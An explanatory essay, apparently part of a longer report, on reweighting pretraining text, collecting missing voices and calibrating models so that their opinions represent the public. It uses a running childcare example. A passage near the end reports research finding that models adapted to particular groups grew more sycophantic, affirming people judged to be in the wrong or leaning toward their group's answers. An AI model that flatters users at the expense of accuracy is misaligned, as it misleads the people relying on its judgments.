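Data Selection with Importance Resampling, or DSIR, weights individual documents so that the chosen text resembles a target collection. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, describe three steps:

1. Count the words and pairs of adjacent words in the target collection and in the raw corpus. To keep this fast, the program assigns them to 10,000 numbered buckets and counts the buckets.
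2. From these counts, estimate how probable each raw document's vocabulary would be in the target collection ($\hat p$) and in the raw corpus ($\hat q$), and give the document the weight $w_i=\hat p(z_i)/\hat q(z_i)$, where $z_i$ is its list of bucket counts.
3. Draw documents at random, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

The weight is a target share divided by an existing share, as in post-stratification. With Wikipedia and books as the target, models trained on the selected text scored 2 to 2.5 percentage points higher on a set of language tasks than models trained on text chosen at random or by a conventional quality filter. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that a document's weight depends partly on its length, which is a technical weakness.

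Using DSIR to make a corpus representative would require a target collection written by a representative sample of people, and hardly any such text exists. Matching vocabulary would also be a poor way to match the public's opinions. DSIR would give nearly the same weight to "Free childcare would help families" and "Free childcare would harm families" because they differ by only one word.

DoReMi works on whole sources, such as Wikipedia or a collection of legal opinions. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, first train a small reference model on the original mixture. They then train a second small model while a program keeps raising the weight $\alpha_i$ of the sources on which it lags furthest behind the first:

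$$\min_\theta\,\max_\alpha\,\sum_i \alpha_i\left[\ell_\theta(D_i)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(D_i)\right]$$

Here $\ell_\theta(D_i)$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(D_i)$ are the two models' average losses per token on source $D_i$. The researchers average the weights over the whole run and use them to sample text for a much larger model. On the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources, this raised the share of general web pages from 11 to 61 percent and cut the share of arXiv's scientific papers from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. The large model reached the accuracy of one trained on the original mixture in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

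A developer could replace the sources with groups of people. DoReMi would then look for a model that predicts every group's writing nearly as well as it could. This is a reasonable idea of fairness, but it differs from representation. A large group with predictable prose might get a small weight and a small group with unusual prose a large one, so nothing in the method would bring agreement on childcare to 46 percent. The weights are also unstable. When the small models had a billion parameters instead of 280 million, the method gave the most weight to a different collection of web pages.

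WebOrganizer, introduced in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. To build it, the researchers had a large language model label sample pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate its labels. They searched for the best mixture of topics, and separately of formats, using small trial models and a regression, much as Olmo 3's developers did. For each search, they trained 512 trial models, optimized the mixture for two question-answering tests, and capped every category at 6.5 times its natural share. They then combined the results by multiplying each page's topic weight by its format weight. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 51.6 to 54.6 percent.

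The choice of test changed whose writing the method favoured. For a test of academic knowledge, it favoured academic writing and pages about science, history and health. For a test of everyday common sense, it favoured tutorials and pages about home and hobbies, fashion and beauty. Pages by quilters and wedding planners, which often scored badly with older quality filters, would presumably do better in the mixture chosen for the common-sense test.

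WebOrganizer would be the easiest tool to adapt. Developers could keep the search but replace the test score with the distance between a model's opinions and a survey's results. They could also raise the weight of particular formats directly. Forum threads and comment sections make up one of the 24 formats, so a developer could count parents' threads about childcare more heavily than articles on the same topic without identifying any authors. This would correct the balance between kinds of writing, but not any imbalance among the parents who post.

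### Labelling the writers

Going further requires knowing who wrote each text, and few pages include that information, though software can often guess it. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) found that language models could infer many personal attributes, including location and age, from forum and social network posts, even after an anonymisation tool had removed the obvious clues. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) detected signs of such traits in Reddit comments with much simpler classifiers, which predicted gender and age better than personality.

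A classifier that is usually right can still produce poor weights. Suppose it correctly identifies 90 percent of each group's texts after the closure. Because A has so many more texts, 45 percent of the texts labeled as B's come from A. Post-stratification on these labels gives 39.1 percent agreement, which corrects less than two fifths of the error. A developer who knew the error rates could restore agreement to 46 percent by using weights of 0.34 and 3.74, but the effective sample size would fall to 36 percent.

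Even that assumes the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to opinion. A classifier trained on typical members of B may well label untypical ones as members of A, and the weights would then make B seem more uniform than it is. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gives a small example of this kind of error. Six leading models misjudged authors' ages in a test where the writing ran against age stereotypes, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The test used only three texts, too few to estimate how often the error occurs.

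The privacy objection is stronger when the guesses are accurate. Reweighting is meant to include people who have little say over AI, but a developer would first have to profile them without asking. The childminder, for example, posted about nursery fees under a made-up name. To weight her post properly, a developer would have to infer and store her age, income and perhaps religion, and do the same for millions of people like her.

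Labelling communities is less intrusive than labelling people. Williams and colleagues tested a Reddit-trained model that learned about groups from forums such as r/AskAGerman, where members answer questions as Germans. But Germans who answer strangers' questions in English on Reddit are an unusual sample of Germans, and giving their posts more weight would not make the sample more representative.

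### Repeating scarce text

Giving a group more weight through sampling means repeating its text. If a developer trains on as many tokens as the corpus holds and gives B a weight of 3.4, each of B's texts appears in training 3.4 times on average, and about a third of A's text goes unused.

Repetition on that scale costs little. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) compared a model that made four passes through 44 billion tokens with one that made a single pass through 178 billion. The first finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher. From several hundred training runs, they estimated how much fresh text repeated text is worth:

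$$D'=U+U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the amount of unique text, $R$ the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ a constant of about 15. By this formula, 3.4 passes through B's text are worth as much as one pass through 3.2 times as much fresh text. Gujarati would need about 60 passes to match its speakers' share of the population, but these would be worth less than one pass through 16 times as much fresh text, which is the limit for any number of repeats.

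Newer results are less encouraging for large models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text, and that the average value of repeated text falls to half after roughly four to ten passes, depending on the training budget. With the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A small language or community has a fixed amount of text, so its weight may have to shrink as models grow. Some runs with heavy repetition ended worse than a single pass would have, an outcome the earlier formula cannot represent.

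Both studies mainly repeated whole corpora, whereas reweighting repeats a small part of a corpus and mixes it with fresh text. Chai and Xiong found a similar pattern in that case, and they found that concentrating the repeats on fewer texts did more harm.

Small trial runs can hide the problem. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small collection of Wikipedia articles with ordinary web pages and looked for the best proportions. A trial with a sixteenth of the planned training text repeated the articles far less often than the full run would. For the largest model, the trial's estimate of the best share of web pages was off by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the article collection to a sixteenth, so that the number of repeats matched, the error fell to 10 points. A developer who tests weights for a small group's text without shrinking that text in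 the same way could easily choose a weight that is much too high.

### From weighted text to weighted answers

Even if a developer solved all these problems and built a corpus with exactly 46 percent agreement, the model might not express agreement 46 percent of the time. The output of a model trained on Andreas's artificial encyclopedia did match each kind of author's share of the text, but real corpora are less tidy.

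Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo the first few tokens of passages from their training data and had each model continue them. All three models' continuations varied less than the original text. On a measure that roughly counts distinguishable continuations, OLMo's training text scored 339. The model's own continuations scored 297 when it sampled from its full probabilities and 219 when it always chose the most likely token. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the experiment does not show which opinions disappear, but minority opinions are the obvious candidates. Post-training can then amplify majority opinions further.

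A group's influence may also rise in jumps. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that a model learns facts from a source only once that source's share of the training mixture passes a threshold. If models learn opinions the same way, tripling a tiny group's share could have no effect, while a slightly larger increase could have a big one.

Consistency in the training text may matter as well as quantity. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines models trained on problems that appear twice, once with the correct answer and once with a false one. The models tend to favour the correct answer, although both answers appear equally often. Judging by the title, this is because correct answers follow a common rule, which makes them easier to learn than unrelated mistakes. On questions of value, the same tendency might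 favour a group whose members argue alike over an equally large group whose members argue in many different ways.

Population shares are therefore only a starting point for the weights. Developers would have to train a model, measure its opinions, adjust the weights and try again, much as Wettig and colleagues did with test scores.

### Whom the weights should match

Every weight also depends on a target population, and the choice of population can matter more than the weighting method. Suppose 80 percent of an assistant's users belong to group A and 20 percent to group B.

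| Target | Agreement in the target | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 46% | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| The assistant's users | 38% | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| No demographic target | Not defined (34.7% in the corpus) | 1 | 1 |

Measured against its users, the assistant's corpus is only about 3 points off. Measured against the whole population, it is off by 11.

**All living people.** The best argument for this target is that models affect people who never use them. A childcare policy that an official drafts with an assistant's help also applies to parents who have never opened a chatbot. Counting everyone equally also avoids giving more influence to people who went online early. But reweighting cannot add text that offline people never wrote. A worldwide average can also be a poor guide to local questions, since a Norwegian and a Nigerian parent who both support free childcare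 may have very different systems in mind. On some questions, majority opinion would be hostile to minorities.

**A model's users.** A developer could match the training text to the people who rely on the model's answers, since it can find out more about them than about humanity. A local newspaper or library might also try to match the public it serves. Gamayun's developers made a similar choice when they put large languages first. But users are a self-selected sample. People whom an assistant serves badly stop using it, so they count for less in the next reweighting. A developer could partly avoid this by targeting the people it hopes to serve, but it would have to name them in advance.

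One option is to set no demographic target. On questions with right answers, such as medical ones, accuracy matters more than balance. This option also avoids profiling writers or treating anyone as a spokesperson for their age group or religion. It is less persuasive on questions of value, such as childcare spending. If the corpus is left unweighted there, A still has 88 percent of the text, a share that resulted from a platform's closure rather than anyone's choice.

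A developer could use more than one target, selecting factual text for accuracy and applying demographic weights only to disputed questions of value, although someone would then have to decide which questions are disputed. A developer could also let users choose. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which the user of a generative model chooses either American or worldwide proportions. If the prompt is "a doctor", a language model looks up the relevant statistics and rewrites the prompt into versions that name different groups in those proportions. Users can choose because the adjustment happens after training. The weights on pretraining text are the same for every user of the finished model, so the developer has to choose a target before training.

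## Collecting missing voices and correcting models after pretraining

Reweighting can only increase the influence of existing text. Survey statisticians face the same limit with responses, so when they can afford it, they prefer to follow up with missing people or remove whatever kept them from taking part. Ipsos, for example, provided tablets to people without internet access.

When group B's remaining writers were less favourable to free childcare than the rest of the group, weighting produced an estimate of 38 percent agreement, but the true figure was 46 percent. If a pollster persuaded 100 randomly chosen members of B to answer, and weighted their answers to match B's 40 percent share of the population, the estimate would be right on average, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. A language model needs far more text than 100 answers. Several kinds of project now collect text that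 crawlers miss, though most organisers have other aims, such as preserving a language or paying authors.

### Corpora that communities build

Some groups have started to produce text in languages with little text online. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) and *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) describe three such collections.

| Languages | Size | Who supplied the text | Terms |
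|---|---|---|---|
| Nine African languages (Thiomi) | Over 601,000 sentences and 385,000 recordings | Contributors paid at least local rates | Any use, with attribution |
| Kidawida, Kalenjin and Dholuo | 30,000 sentences each | People the project team knew | Unrestricted access |
| Yoruba (ÌròyìnSpeech) | 24,905 sentences | Openly licensed news and the project team | Non-commercial use, with attribution |

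Assuming 20 tokens per sentence, the Thiomi text contains about 12 million tokens, and Olmo 3's main pretraining mixture is roughly half a million times larger. Collections as small as Thiomi's are more useful for narrower tools, such as speech recognisers. One built with the Thiomi data gets about 3 words in 100 wrong on a standard Swahili test, and the project offers its applications free to community members.

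These corpora add few opinions. A model can learn Yoruba grammar from sentences that a research team adapted from the news, but not what Yoruba-speaking parents think about childcare. The Kenyan team took a year to collect its 90,000 sentences. Many people were keen to help preserve their languages, but the team concluded that larger datasets would require money to recruit more contributors.

Communities that build a corpus can set the terms for its use, while members of a web forum usually have no such control over their posts. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) describes a collection whose Twi section includes culturally protected proverbs. Companies must ask GhanaNLP for permission to use the data, and GhanaNLP decides case by case.

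### Speech and interviews

Many people who never write in public do speak in public. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) describes a project that uses speech recognition to transcribe YouTube videos in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. The researchers publish their scripts, the transcripts and the video identifiers, but not the audio or the speakers' identities. They also plan to let video creators opt out. A market trader filmed by someone else would not have that choice, so this is another form of proxy consent.

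Interviewers can ask people about subjects they might never raise themselves. For *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), 15 social scientists held 161 interviews on topics such as public services and social mobility. Six experts then labelled each passage with the person's attitude and wrote out the reasoning behind it. The researchers also gathered 44,021 interview dialogues from public videos and oral history books. Interviews are expensive, but they can draw out the experience behind an opinion, which multiple-choice surveys leave out.

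### A licence for Norwegian newspapers

Collective licences bring in existing text that its owners have not released for training. Norway is the best-documented case. In 2023 its rightsholders demanded payment for AI training, and the government asked the National Library to measure what their text was worth. The library was well placed because it had digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85 percent of the newspapers ever published in the country, according to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024).

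The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) reports on 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. Adding copyrighted books and newspapers expanded the training corpus from 40 to 82 billion words. The researchers also took a model trained without copyrighted material and trained it further on one kind of text at a time. Newspapers raised its average score across nine skills by 6.4 percent and non-fiction books raised it by 3.2 percent, while fiction lowered it by 1.4 percent. Copyrighted text made very little difference when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English. The tests covered skills such as translation and reading comprehension, and did not measure whose opinions the models expressed.

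The library then signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets out the terms:

- **Payment:** 45 million kroner (about €4 million) for 2026, rising with consumer prices. For the 9 billion newspaper words in the earlier experiments, that would be 5 kroner per thousand words a year.
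- **Text:** newspaper articles at least a year old. Books, magazines and pictures are outside the agreement.
- **Use:** the library may train general models and share them free of charge, but may not pass on the text or build models that deliver news services.
- **Withdrawal:** rightsholders can exclude their work from future training. Models that the library has already released stay in circulation.

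If Norway's Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor for the purpose, the licence will also cover rightsholders whom Kopinor does not represent. Their work would then be in the sample unless they object, which should make them far more likely to be included than separate negotiations could.

The library also made it a condition of the contract that the text remaining after any withdrawals be representative in "volume, language, genre, and time period". Either party can renegotiate or leave if a basic assumption of the deal changes. The four criteria don't cover politics or people, so if most of the newspapers on one side of a debate withdrew, the remaining text could still meet all of them.

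In May 2026 the National Library of Norway (2026) released Borealis, a family of assistants with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The library built them on Google's Gemma 3, so training on the Norwegian text came after Google's pretraining on an unpublished corpus. *Borealis 1B*, a model description by the hosting company Featherless, states that this version used only a limited subset of the protected press text. Given the small effect on models that started from Mistral, Norwegian newspapers may have had little influence on Borealis's dispositions. Newspaper text also includes the words of someone like a childminder only if a newspaper quoted her. The clearest beneficiaries so far are the rightsholders, who are paid, and people who want an assistant that writes good Norwegian.

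Other countries are at an earlier stage. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency said in evidence to the UK Parliament that direct deals tend to be between large AI developers and large publishers. Her agency has been preparing a collective licence, and Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reports that publishers of any size could join a related scheme from March. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licences can never cover most of the content that models train on, and proposes collective payment instead. European law complicates such plans, and Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, asks whether Nordic copyright societies may sell licences for uses that copyright exceptions already allow.

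### Calibrating answers to a survey

A developer can also correct the model's answers without changing the training text. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys. The researchers obtained each model's distribution over the possible answers by asking it either for percentages or for a single answer several times. They then fitted a regression to predict the percentage of people who chose an answer from the model's percentage for it. For new questions, they put each of the model's percentages through the regression and rescaled the results to total 100.

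Suppose a model gives 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent to the four answers about free childcare, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the regression maps a share $x$ to $0.1+0.6x$. The corrected shares are 52, 22, 16 and 10 percent. The alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced rises from 0.80 to 0.95 for group B and from 0.50 to 0.65 for group A.

Calibration improved the score in 94.8 percent of the combinations of model, survey and method, and the average gain was 16.3 points out of 100. One to ten examples, each consisting of one group's answers to one question, were usually enough. Telling the model which group to imitate did not reliably help. When the researchers asked for percentages directly, the gains were much smaller, about 5 points for the five main models, because those answers were already closer to people's.

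The researchers fitted one regression for all groups, and it helped some more than others. With directly stated percentages, the average score for Western Africa rose from 80.6 to 89.4, while Northern Europe's fell from 86.2 to 84.1. Few of the differences for single groups were statistically significant.

Much of this improvement probably comes from making the models less certain. As Kambhatla and colleagues describe it, the regression uses only the size of each percentage, not which answer it belongs to, so it can correct a model's exaggeration but not a lean to the left. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 main combinations that named no group ended with the same score, 80.3, after starting anywhere from 46.5 to 75.3. Most likely, the regression produced the same value whatever percentage the model gave. Rescaling would then give every answer an equal share, which scores well with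 many groups, as it did with A and B.

Calibration also changes only the percentages. It can improve an estimate of public opinion, but it doesn't change what the model writes when a parent asks about nursery fees.

### Feedback and rules from a broad sample

Developers can change what an assistant writes by training it on the preferences of a wider range of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected such preferences from 1,500 English-speaking online workers, who came from 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised training, describes how participants first answered questions about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how AI should behave. They then started conversations on subjects of their choice, rated replies from up to four models, and continued with the one they liked best. Each rating is linked to the participant's profile, so a developer could weight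 ratings by age or country without guessing who gave them.

PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In a sample of that size, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of almost 6 points even with perfectly random sampling, and a group that makes up 5 percent of the population has about 15 members. The samples still leave out people who are offline or don't speak English.

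In 2023, Anthropic tried an approach called Collective Constitutional AI. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on them. Anthropic then trained one model on the resulting "public constitution" and compared it with a model trained on the company's own constitution. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public model performed as well or better, but the process amounted to a kind of majority rule. Under a simple majority vote, free childcare would fail with 46 percent support overall, even if 70 percent of one group wanted it.

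*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the experiment showed public input is feasible, but argues that public institutions rather than companies should have authority over AI. Researchers also helped word the public constitution, so *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such principles, used statements taken directly from participants instead of the finished document.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep minority views in the constitution of a national model, using Denmark as the example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. To count as contested, a disagreement must persist after informed discussion, be tied to a recognisable group, and concern values rather than facts. The childcare dispute between A and B would qualify, so the constitution would include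 both positions and record who holds them. An assistant could then present both or refer the decision to a person.

The evidence for this plan comes from a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. Real participants may be harder to classify as acting in good or bad faith, and the simulation does not show that a model would handle contested provisions well.

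### What a good match can hide

Two studies from 2026 suggest that matching a group's answers is a weak test. In one, by Williams and colleagues, models poorly reproduced the links between a group's opinions. The team measured how strongly the average answers to each pair of survey questions rise and fall together across ten groups, then compared the human and model patterns. The patterns from two random halves of the human data had a correlation of 0.999. The correlation with the human pattern was only 0.090 for the model trained on the groups' Reddit posts and 0.158 for the model told to imitate each group. Both used the same small base model, so larger models may do better.

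Fitting a model to a group can also change other aspects of its behaviour. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They adapted four models to 13 groups of Americans in three ways, including direct preference optimisation on each group's most common survey answers. On held-out questions where the groups' most common answers differed, direct preference optimisation increased the share of questions on which models chose their own group's answer from 29 to 41 percent.

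The gains were unequal even though the compared groups had the same amount of training data. Models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap. The models' match to women's answers improved about three times as much as their match to men's.

The researchers then gave the models trivia questions and 200 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Models adapted to Republicans affirmed these posters less than before in all four cases, while models adapted to Democrats affirmed them more in three of the four. But the models adapted to Democrats were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Because these changes partly cancel out, an average over all the measures would greatly understate them.

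None of the test prompts revealed who was asking, so the study does not show that models flatter members of their own group. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a model may judge a family quarrel differently because it has absorbed a group's moral views, not because it is flattering the user. They trained each version only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

### Choosing between new text and later correction

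Correcting a model after pretraining is easier than collecting missing voices for a developer who needs a quick improvement. Calibration requires little more than a few existing survey results. A written constitution takes more work, but outsiders can read it, dispute a clause and ask for a revision. Nobody can inspect the influence of 9 billion newspaper words in the same way, and a newspaper that withdraws its articles cannot remove them from a finished model.

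New text can supply the circumstances behind people's opinions, which survey percentages leave out. A figure of 70 percent support does not show, for example, that a childminder turns families away because subsidy payments arrive late. If she describes this in an interview, a model trained on the transcript could learn both her opinion and the circumstances behind it, and use them to answer questions that pollsters did not ask.

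A model may not learn people's reasons even when they are in its training data. Lin and colleagues trained three small models on their interviews and survey records to predict people's attitudes from a demographic profile and a topic. Accuracy rose to between 55 and 57 percent, compared with 45 percent for the best general-purpose model they tested. But the overlap between the reasons the models generated and those the experts had recorded barely changed, from 0.12 at best to about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap is a harsh test, because people with the same profile can have different reasons and can word the same reason differently.

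Researchers can also use each approach to check the other. They could pay a random sample of parents, including some who never post online, to talk at length about childcare and to answer a separate questionnaire. They would train a model on the interviews and keep the questionnaire for testing. If training moved the model's answers closer to the parents' answers, including the links between opinions, the interviews would have added information that calibration to a few percentages cannot provide.
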